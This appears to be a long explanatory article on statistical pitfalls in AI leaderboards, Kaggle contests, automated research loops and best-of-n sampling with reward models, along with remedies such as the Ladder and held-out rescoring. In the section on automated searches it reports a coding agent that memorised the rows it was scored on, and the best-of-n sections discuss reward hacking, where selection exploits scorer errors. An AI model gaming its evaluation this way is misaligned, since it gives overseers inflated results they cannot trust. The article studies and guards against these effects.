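In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), Moondra, Lanka and colleagues analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They concluded that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable because none beats another more than 53% of the time. They also noted that only 50 points separated the first model from the 50th on the Arena's website in May 2026.

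A 53% win rate means that the two models are close, but they can still be distinguished with enough votes. With 89,000 votes on 52 models, each model takes part in about 3,400 battles, so the difference between two ratings has a standard error of roughly 8 points. A 53% win rate corresponds to a gap of 21 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. The 50-point gap on the website corresponds to a win rate of 57%, higher than the 53% that Moondra and colleagues give for it. There are therefore enough votes to distinguish the first model from the 50th, but not most models with adjacent ranks.

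Moondra and colleagues found that voters in different languages prefer different models. When they ranked models separately for each language family, the five models at the top of the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4 was among those five but came last among voters in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic. Some of this movement is noise, since small groups of votes give unreliable rankings. But the models' ratings spread out much less when votes were grouped at random than when they were grouped by language.

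They also report that roughly 70% of the votes cancel out, meaning that each is matched by an opposite vote between the same two models. That alone does not show that voters disagree about which model is better. If everyone agreed that A gives the better answer to 64% of requests, 72% of the votes between A and B would cancel.

### Ranking rules that resist near-copies

A company can also benefit from noise by publicly entering several nearly identical models. Hays and colleagues prove that this helps the company under the Arena's method if the model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning and there are enough models and votes. They call it the "lottery ticket" effect, since each copy gets its own votes and so its own chance of a lucky rating. Adding a copy also slightly changes its rivals' ratings, but this effect shrinks as votes accumulate. If ten companies have equally good models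 and one submits five copies, its chance of coming first rises from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%.

To measure how much a model gains from extra copies, researchers treated the Arena's published ratings of 1 January 2026 as the true ratings, simulated the votes and added up to five copies of each model in turn. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The gains were larger in specialised rankings, such as the one for coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer.

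You-Rank-We-Rank, a proposed remedy, asks each company to rank its own models in advance. The Arena then caps each model's rating at the lowest rating among the models the company ranked above it. Suppose two copies of a model get 1,500 and 1,512 points. If the company ranked the first copy higher, the second drops to 1,500. If it ranked the second copy higher, both keep their ratings. Since the company cannot know which copy will be luckier, its best rating is 1,506 on average, the same as with one copy. The Arena does not have to detect which models are copies.

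The rule sometimes gives companies a reason to misreport. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight model, but only the open one has a chance of leading its category. If the company ranks the closed model first, an unlucky rating for that model would drag the open one down too, so the company does better to rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues solve this by applying the rule separately within each category, which requires the Arena to define the categories in advance.

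Companies may also be wrong about which of their models is best, and more votes would not correct the ranking. A second version of the rule therefore ignores the company's order whenever the votes clearly separate two models. Private testing could even help companies rank their models correctly, as long as the Arena leaves those votes out of the public rating.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, proposes a ranking rule for users with differing tastes that would also limit how far near-copies can crowd the top. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so the top three are a, b and c, which the minority likes least. The proposed rule requires that, for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer some lower-ranked model to all of the top k. Here 40%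 of users, more than the allowed third, prefer f to all of the top three, so f would have to move into the top three. The same would happen if a, b and c were near-copies of one model.

Their algorithm cannot guarantee that limit exactly. For a single list of k models, it guarantees that the share of dissatisfied users stays below about 16/k, and the guarantee for a full ranking is looser by a further constant factor. Neither guarantee limits dissatisfaction within the top 16 places, although the algorithm did much better in experiments with Arena data. The algorithm also needs each user to compare many pairs of models, with more pairs for longer lists. It does not stop a company from entering several copies to improve its chance of first place.

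## Repeated use of one test set, in Kaggle contests and automated search

Yang and Chen's calculation holds only if a company settles on its variants before it sees any scores. Most entrants in machine-learning contests instead submit a model, look at its score, change the model and submit again, sometimes hundreds of times, and every score comes from the same test data. Programs that search for better prompts or training methods now run the same cycle automatically. When an entrant keeps a change because the score rose, the change may have helped only by chance on that particular test set. Researchers call the accumulated effect of such changes adaptive overfitting.

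### Public and private leaderboards

In a typical Kaggle contest, the organisers publish the test examples but not the correct answers. Entrants send in answers to all the examples. Kaggle scores them on two parts of the test set, without revealing which example belongs to which part. The score on the public part appears on a leaderboard straight away. The score on the private part stays hidden until the contest ends, and it alone decides the prizes. (The basketball contest needs no such split, because nobody knows the results when entries close.)

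A contest on finding traces of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data drew nearly 2,000 participants. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team that led the public leaderboard finished 8th on the private one. It had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its plotted results had a sharp peak on the public data but no peak at the same place on the private data.

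### How random submissions climb

An entrant can climb a public leaderboard without learning anything about the problem. *The Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, describes how to do it in a contest with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, discards those that score below 50%, and combines the rest by majority vote on each example.

If the public part has 4,000 examples and the attacker makes 500 random submissions, the luckiest submission will be right on about 52.4% of the public examples. The 250 or so that score above 50% average only 50.6%, but their small advantages add up, so a majority vote among them is right on about 58%. On the private examples the vote is right half the time, because the public scores carry no information about those examples.

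The attacker's gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of public examples, so four times as many submissions roughly double it. Kaggle limits how often entrants may submit, which slows the attack. It also rounds scores to five decimal places, but with 4,000 public examples, each one changes the score by 0.00025, and the rounding doesn't hide a change of that size.

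### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is the Ladder, an algorithm that shows entrants a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. The algorithm also rounds the scores it shows to the nearest multiple of that margin. If an entrant's best error rate is 25% and the margin is one point, a submission with 24.5% errors leaves the displayed score at 25%, and one with 23.7% errors changes it to 24%.

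Organisers may not know in advance what margin suits a contest, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own:

margin = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation, across the public examples, of the difference between the new submission's errors and those of the previous best. The margin is therefore one standard error of the gap between the two. A submission that is exactly as good as the previous best has about a 16% chance of passing.

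For random submissions on 4,000 examples, the margin is 1.1 points. If the first submission scores 50%, the next new score the Ladder shows must be at least 51.1%, which about 8% of random submissions reach. The two after that must be at least 52.2%, which about 0.2% reach, and 53.4%, which about one in 90,000 reach. After 500 submissions, the attacker has seen perhaps three different scores and has almost nothing to combine. In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the Ladder's score was off by no more than the luckiest random submission's score would be.

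They also prove a limit on the error that holds whatever strategy entrants use. This limit grows with the cube root of log k, where k is the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises it by about a quarter. Under Kaggle's method, the same increase can make the error ten times as large.

The guarantee assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so guarding against someone with ten accounts takes ten times as much data. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the public part of the test set is small.

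Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder changed the order of only two of the top ten on the private leaderboard and three on the public one. This suggests that it does honest entrants little harm, but hardly any overfitting had occurred in this contest, so the rerun could not show that it helps.

### What 120 contests showed

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests. All were classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions, 34 of them scored by accuracy and 86 by four other measures. Entrants see only the public score, so overfitting would make public scores higher than private ones.

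For each accuracy contest, they plotted every submission's private score against its public score, and in 33 of the 34 contests the points lay close to the line where the two are equal. Then they looked only at the top 10% by public score, where overfitting should be worst. Of the four contests with the most submissions, two still showed close agreement and two showed gaps of about one point. Finally, they calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce gaps as large as the real ones. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions.

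One of the two contests with a gap between public and private scores was run by the insurer Allstate and drew 24,532 submissions. Near the top of the ranking, its public scores were about one percentage point higher than its private scores. With 59,657 public and 139,199 private examples and accuracies near 55%, chance typically produces a gap of only about 0.24 points, so the difference was probably not due to chance, though it was small given how many submissions had used the same data. In the other contest, on speech recognition, the private scores were higher than the public ones, which overfitting cannot cause.

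Five of the 34 contests had much larger average gaps. Roelofs and colleagues traced most of these to the data. One contest's public part had 90 examples, and another's private part had 100. A third used brain recordings from only seven people and did not split them randomly. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, though they say a reliable recommendation would need a broader study.

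Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for why thousands of submissions did so little harm. Entrants who use the public score only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their last one are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Test sets were also large, and entrants' models tend to make the same mistakes. Blum and Hardt found that the top 50 submissions in the photo contest were highly correlated, so their scores differed less by chance.

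Roelofs and colleagues studied only classification. They had no error rates on individual examples for the other 86 contests, so they could not separate overfitting from noise in those. They also did not study changes in rank, which can be large even when every score is nearly right. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores mostly move together but can vary considerably. Entrants in these contests knew that only the private score would earn a prize, so they had little reason to exploit the public one. That incentive is absent in an automated search that keeps whatever scores best.

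### The winner's curse on the private leaderboard

The private leaderboard removes the effect of repeated use, but the winner's score on it is still inflated by luck. Suppose 200 teams each have a true accuracy of 80% and are scored on 8,400 private examples. The top private score will be about 1.2 percentage points too high if the teams' errors are independent, and about 0.85 points too high if they correlate at 0.5. The winner's public score is no better an estimate, since the winner spent the contest tuning against it. An unbiased estimate needs a third set of examples that played no part in either ranking.

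The order of the top places can be uncertain too. In the photo contest, Blum and Hardt compared the leader of the public leaderboard with each of the next nine submissions on the private data. After correcting for the nine comparisons, they found that only those in 8th and 9th place differed significantly from the leader. In the Higgs contest, by contrast, resampling the test data left the winner in first place, although the second and third could have changed places.

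### Searches that run themselves

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent improves the code that trains a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent changes the code, trains the model for about five minutes and measures the validation loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change. The agent ran 126 experiments in one overnight run. In a two-day run, it tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped.

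Those 20 changes also worked on larger models, where they cut the time to match GPT-2, an early language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is good evidence that the gains were not just luck, since the larger models were a new test. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's proposal to have many agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger scales, which would make such a test part of the search.

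Most loops have far less data behind each decision. A change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard error of the measurement has a 16% chance of appearing to help, and when it does, it looks better by 0.5 standard errors on average. If most proposed changes are harmful, a loop that keeps every apparent gain can make the system steadily worse while logging only improvements.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks, including maths word problems and sorting questions by type. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small selection set. They also scored every version on 600 questions that the loop never used, to measure whether the rewrites helped or did harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence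 instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting.

The table shows how far the current version's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy after 11 to 20 rounds, minus the same difference for the original instruction.

| Questions in the selection set | Average excess, in points |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 1.7 |

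The excess does not grow with every round, and part of the reason may be that a lucky score makes the next change harder to accept. If the current version scored five points too high, a new one has to make up those five points as well, unless it shares the same luck. This has much the same effect as the Ladder's margin. Consistent with this, with 16 questions, changes that replaced an already selected version overstated their gains by 5.2 points, against 9.7 predicted for a fresh selection set. However, the loop may also keep a version that was chosen partly by luck and reject better ones.

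Two existing prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, had the same problem. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's reported gains were too high by 26 points and MIPROv2's by 7.

Agents can also cheat. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents (2026)* had coding agents write software to analyse recordings of Quran recitation. One agent limited itself to general solutions even when this lowered its score, while another memorised the rows it was scored on. Each behaved the same way in all its runs. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) prevents this cheating by keeping the test data out of the agent's computing environment, so only the operator can run the final evaluation.

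### What happened to the gains on a second attempt

A gain found by an agent can shrink because the winning program was lucky on the data used to select it, or because the idea behind it works less well when someone implements it again. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured both effects on 18 classification tasks. For each task they wrote four ideas for improving a standard method and had a language model write five programs for each. They chose the idea with the best average score on development data and kept its best program. Then they scored that program on separate data and compared it with twelve new programs written from the same idea.

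| How the model wrote the programs | Gain of the chosen program on development data | Gain of the same program on separate data | Average gain of new programs for the same idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few calls with fixed limits | 0.72 points | 0.48 points | 0.10 points |
| A longer session as an agent | 1.48 points | 0.80 points | 0.35 points |

The gains are measured in points of accuracy over the standard method. Rescoring on held-out data corrects for the first drop, which is enough for someone who will reuse the program itself. It is weak evidence about the idea, which new implementations test better.

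The second drop is less certain than it looks, because some of the new programs failed to run and Ning and colleagues count failures as losses. A few tasks also account for most of the drop. Among programs that followed the idea faithfully, the agent's drop was 0.33 points, and leaving out one task reduced it to 0.01.

Gains can vanish even when the program stays the same, because training depends on random numbers. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) used a coding agent to improve federated learning, in which many devices train one model without sharing their data. On a breast cancer dataset, the agent's best method did not keep its margin when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. On a set of face photographs, the chosen method was slightly worse than the baseline after five seeds. The researchers therefore recommend using such searches to find candidates, not to make final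 claims.

### SIREN

People who tune a prompt usually report the score of the best version. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that the useful number is how well the whole procedure, including the search, will do on new questions. Their method, SIREN, starts after the search ends.

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates that the search produced. In the main experiments this was six or ten prompts or programs.
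2. Take a pool of questions that the search never used, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on one half and turn the scores into weights, with larger weights for better candidates.
4. Score every candidate on the other half and take the weighted average of these scores.
5. Repeat with ten different splits and average the ten results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap.

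The third step uses the multiplicative-weights formula that Frongillo and colleagues applied to forecasting contests, with a candidate's score (as a fraction between 0 and 1) in place of a forecaster's total and 1/τ in place of η. A smaller τ gives more weight to the highest-scoring candidate. Splitting the pool separates choosing from scoring within each round, and repeating the split keeps the result from depending on a single lucky division.

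Without rerunning the search, SIREN's bootstrap calculates how much each question contributed to the final estimate, both through the scores in step 4 and through the weights in step 3. It then subtracts the average contribution from each one, multiplies the difference by a random number from a normal distribution, and adds up the results. Doing this 2,000 times shows how much the estimate would vary with a different set of questions. Each question gets the same random number for every model, so comparisons between models account for questions that are hard for all of them.

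Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with eleven open models on maths and law questions, using two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 cases. They compared each estimate with a reference value from 100,000 random splits. The best candidate's score on the whole pool averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average was within 0.2 points. Using SIREN, they correctly determined whether the tuned system beat the untuned one in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 using the best candidate's score.

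These results are biased toward SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's own weights. In the experiments τ was 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If one of ten candidates scores 35% and the rest 30%, it gets 10.5% of the weight and each of the others just under 10%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and someone who deploys the best candidate should expect to do better than that average. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the errors were nearly identical, at 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about tuning in 165 cases.

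The best candidate's score was barely inflated in these experiments, probably because the shortlists were short, the candidates were similar and the pool contained more than 1,100 questions that the search had not seen. The first two steps provided most of the protection. SIREN's uncertainty estimates describe only the frozen shortlist, and a second search might produce a different one.

### Records that need statistical proof

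Some communities no longer accept a record based on a single run. Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* is a contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Entrants must run their method enough times to show, at a significance level of 1%, that its average loss is 3.28 or lower. Without this rule, they could rerun an unchanged method until one run reached the target by chance.

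djdumpling (2026), a contributor, puts the noise in an average of eight runs at about 0.0014, which implies about 0.004 for a single run. The best of 100 runs of the same method would then have a loss about 0.01 below the method's average. To pass the test with eight runs, the average has to be about 0.004 below the target. djdumpling tries each idea once, which eliminates about a third of them, and then runs the rest eight times.

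Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 runs in a version of the contest that counts training steps. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. Results had to clear a statistical threshold "to prevent seed hacking".

Among 100 methods whose true average loss is exactly at the target, about one will pass a 1% test by chance. The runs that led an entrant to choose a method also overstate its quality on average, so only runs made after the choice are fair evidence. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent for aerospace problems that follows this rule. The agent first measures how much results vary between random seeds, then reruns its best result with new seeds and accepts the gain only if it clearly exceeds that variation.

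OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, for language models that fit in 16 megabytes, requires a fixed margin of improvement, as the Ladder does. According to a guide on Mintlify, a new record must beat the previous one by 0.005, and the improvement must be significant at the 1% level.

### Held-out rescoring as a procedure

Held-out rescoring needs data that nobody uses until the choice is final. If developers look at the result and then go back to tuning, the reserved data becomes another public leaderboard. Xu and colleagues split their data in half, which suits a study of how large the bias is, but someone who wants to find a good candidate and also report its score has to decide how to divide the data.

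Suppose 2,000 tasks are available and the candidates solve about 70% of them. Reserving some tasks for the winner's final score leaves fewer for choosing the winner, which makes the selection noisier, but reserving too few leaves that final score uncertain.

| Tasks reserved | Increase in the noise of selection | 95% margin of error on the winner's new score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | ±6.4 points |
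| 500 | 15% | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 41% | ±2.8 points |

Reserving a quarter of the tasks has little effect on the selection, but reserving only a tenth gives a score too imprecise to be useful. A margin of ±2 points would need about 2,000 reserved tasks. Developers who only want to know whether the search improved on its starting point should score both versions on the same reserved tasks. Hu and Tang found that 64 reserved questions were enough to remove the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Reducing that error to 2 points would take nine times as many questions, or 576.

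Rescoring corrects the reported score but does not necessarily improve the search. Hu and Tang tried choosing a candidate on half of the selection set and keeping it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than keeping whichever candidate scored higher.

Suppose 100 equally good candidates take a test of 500 tasks, with independent errors and a 70% success rate. On average, the top score is about 5.1 points too high. Rescoring only the winner on 500 new tasks removes this bias, but a developer may prefer to rescore several finalists and pick the best. If the developer rescores the top five and reports the highest new score, that score is still about 2.4 points too high on average, because it is again the highest of several noisy scores. The bias is smaller because the developer is choosing among five scores instead of 100. Removing it takes a third set of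 tasks, used only to score the final choice.

The second choice can still be worth making when the candidates' true success rates differ. If those rates have a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the same as the noise, the winner of the first test is on average 3.6 points better than the typical candidate. Testing all 100 candidates on another 500 tasks would raise this to 4.2 points but take 50,000 more attempts. Testing only five finalists would take 2,500 attempts and give part of the improvement.

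Developers should choose among the finalists by pooling each one's old and new scores, weighted by number of tasks. The old scores still carry information about quality, and if the noise is equal and the true success rates follow a normal distribution, no other ranking does better on average. When reporting the winner's score, developers should normally use only the new tasks, because pooling the two scores equally would keep half of the 5.1 points.

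With few candidates, pooling can also make the reported score more accurate. If two equally good candidates each took 500 tasks, the winner's first score is only 1.2 points too high on average. Pooling it with a score from 500 new tasks gives a typical error of about 1.5 points, against 2.05 for the new score alone. The advantage disappears at about twelve equally good, independent candidates, and with 100 the pooled score has a typical error of 2.8 points. Even with two candidates, the pooled score is 0.6 points too high on average, so a claim to have beaten a rival should rest on the new tasks alone.

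## Choosing the best of many answers from one model

The same kind of selection can happen within a single reply. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to one question, a scorer rates each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The scorer is usually a reward model, which developers train on pairs of answers that people have compared, but a general-purpose model told to act as a judge can also do this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

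Here the entrants are the answers, and the noise is the scorer's error. A reward model that overrates an answer will overrate it again the next time, whereas a model's luck on a benchmark changes with a fresh set of tasks.

### What sixteen answers gain

Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above the mean.

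The top-scoring answer's quality is only about 1.25 above average, because when quality and error vary equally, only half of a score's lead over the average reflects quality, on average. A perfect scorer would have found an answer 1.77 above average, and would have needed only six answers to reach 1.25.

Under these assumptions, more answers always help. With 1,000 answers, the chosen one scores 4.6 above average and has a quality of 2.3. The score is twice the quality, but the user still gets a better answer than with n = 16.

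### Answers that the scorer judges badly

Scorers are more accurate on some answers than on others. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers are of a familiar kind, with a scorer error of 0.5, and the other 8 are unusual, with an error of 2. Both groups have the same average quality and the same spread in quality. The unusual answers' scores spread twice as widely, so one of them ranks first about 86% of the time.

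The chosen answer then scores about 3.3 above average, but its quality is only 0.84. Discarding the eight unusual answers before choosing would raise the quality to 1.27. Most of the chosen answers are ones the scorer judges least reliably, just as the erratic entrants outranked the steady one in the first ranking example.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) explains why testing a reward model beforehand can miss its errors. The reward model may be accurate on the answers a language model typically writes but inaccurate on the ones best-of-n typically selects.

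### The first measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of the chosen answer changes with n, the number of answers to choose from. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then chose answers with a small model and scored those answers with the gold model.

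The gold score rose with n at first and later fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. They called this overoptimization, and others call it reward hacking. Their formula for best-of-n is

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the output from what the model would usually write, and α and β are constants that depend on the scorer. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

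Under the formula, the gain declines slowly after its peak, because d grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n. If the gain peaks at n = 1,000, picking the best of 60,000 answers still gives 91% of that peak gain. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

The model with equal variances predicts a steady rise, so the fall needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues also conclude, from their own version of that calculation, that independent, normally distributed errors alone could not have produced the fall.

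### Heavy-tailed errors

Picking the highest-scoring answer can fail when the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and examines the expected quality of answers that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is much less so, expected quality returns to that of an average answer as the threshold rises without limit. Extreme selection then achieves nothing, much as it did for Denrell and colleagues' simulated firms with long-tailed luck. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as the threshold does.

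Kwa and colleagues also examined two real reward models, and one gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model, which suggests that its errors are light-tailed too. Heavy tails are therefore more a danger with future scorers than an established cause of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. The theorem about light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

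### When wrong answers have more varied scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers a simpler explanation that requires only normal distributions. It studies questions whose answers are either right or wrong, where best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers have a higher average score but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, the result depends mainly on the averages when there are few answers and on the spreads when there are many, as in March's competition between firms.

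The highest of n normal scores is roughly the average plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n). Setting this equal for right and wrong answers gives the n at which wrong answers catch up:

n* ≈ exp((difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviation)²))

Suppose a model is right half the time. Its right answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and its wrong answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives n* = e², or about 7. The table shows the exact chances for this example.

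| Answers written | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the top-scoring answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 61% |
| 5 | 97% | 65% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6% |

The model almost always writes a right answer somewhere among 256, but the scorer picks a wrong one two times out of three.

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 combinations of a model and a maths or coding problem, with 10,000 answers to each and six reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but in most settings wrong answers had the larger variance, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall as n, the number of answers to choose from, grows. Accuracy with the reward models often improved slowly, levelled off or got worse as n grew, even though the chance that at least one answer was right rose quickly. Even when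 right answers have the larger variance, the chance of picking a wrong one shrinks only as a power of n, whereas with a perfect scorer it shrinks exponentially.

The largest useful n also depends on how much data trained the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the best achievable gain by about 40%. Their theory suggests raising n roughly in proportion to the amount of data, because a larger n risks overoptimization. The slow growth is more certain than the exact curve, because a plain logarithm fitted their main results almost as well.

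### Several scorers instead of one

Averaging several scorers reduces the errors they don't share. In the example with 16 answers, averaging five scorers with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and raises the chosen answer's quality from 1.25 to 1.61. If half of each scorer's error variance is common to all five, quality rises only to 1.40, and adding more such scorers cannot raise it above 1.44. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, its result approaches that of a scorer with only the shared bias left.

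Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and again used a larger reward model as the true judge. They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When choosing among up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the penalized average showed no overoptimization. The plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, which is about how often human labellers disagree. The ensembles' final results were about 30% better than a single reward model's with clean labels and about 75% better with noisy ones.

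Experiments with human preference data were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues had models summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one written without selection. It won 85.3% of the time when a single scorer chose it, 87.3% with five scorers that shared their pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text), and 90% with five that were pretrained separately.

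Averaging several scorers does not remove errors that they all share. When Eisenstein and colleagues used such ensembles to train a model, rather than to pick among its answers, the share of replies in list format rose to about half, compared with about 8% in the human preference data, because all the scorers rated lists too highly.

### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

An ensemble detects uncertainty through disagreement. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity directly with a small extra network. They train it on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so the size of the prediction error shows how far an answer is from the familiar kind. They then choose the answer with the highest

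score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one of their examples, a long and wrong answer ranked 1st of 1,000 by reward alone and 996th after the penalty.

The table gives the percentage of questions that a 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly. "Peak" is the best result at any n up to 512. Yu and colleagues trained the extra network only on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. MATH-500 has harder maths, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

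| Test | Reward alone: peak | Reward alone: n = 512 | Reward with penalty: peak | Reward with penalty: n = 512 | Penalty alone: n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removes most of the decline. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, using the reward model at that point did more harm than good, and adding a penalty could only reduce the harm. The decline there is also far steeper than the 2022 formula would suggest with a peak at 1,000.

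If the scorer is good, caution can mean missing unusual answers that are exceptionally good. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, therefore adjust how cautious the selection is for each question. Their method is less cautious when high scores are rare and more cautious when many answers score near the top of the scale. It beat fixed strategies in a range of tests on maths, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

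### Fewer answers, or a second judge

The remedy that takes the least compute is to write fewer answers. A developer can find a good number of answers, n, by trying several values on questions with known answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that comparing candidate scorers in this way requires no training, only a set of answers and a more trustworthy judge to check them.

Yano and colleagues propose a rule that works without known answers. After each new answer, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher average as that of the right answers, and stops if wrong answers seem about to catch up. The rule improved accuracy and saved computing on questions where too many answers did harm, but it did not improve accuracy elsewhere. It never stops before 32 answers, because the approximation behind it is poor when there are few answers.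 In the example where accuracy peaks at 65% with five answers, it would have fallen to 56% by then.

Stopping after a few answers also gives up gains that a better scorer could have found. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with three methods that train the model to earn a higher reward. For a given change in the model's behaviour, best-of-n came close to the largest gain mathematically possible, and the training methods fell well short. Reaching the top of the range took almost 10,000 answers per question. But the gain is in the scorer's own reward, so a method this efficient at raising it will also be efficient at exploiting the scorer's errors.

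A second, independent judge can rescore the chosen answer, which is the equivalent of held-out rescoring. It has to be a different judge because the first one would repeat its error. In the equal-variance example, the second judge would on average give the chosen answer 1.25, its true quality, instead of 2.5. Averaging both judges' scores before choosing would also raise the quality of the chosen answer, from 1.25 to 1.44.

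Eisenstein and colleagues show that a second judge checks the first scorer better if the two were pretrained separately. Reward models that shared the first scorer's pretraining rated its chosen answers lower than it did, but still too high, while those with separate pretraining rated them markedly lower. Two separately pretrained reward models picked different answers from the same 16 more than half the time. In the experiments that trained a model on the reward, a general-purpose judge that had never seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than a large reward model trained on that data.

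### When the checker is sound

All of these problems come from error in the scorer. The winner's curse disappears if the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. The standard example is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. If one of 10,000 attempted proofs passes, it is as valid as if it had been the only attempt, although the 9,999 failures used computing time.

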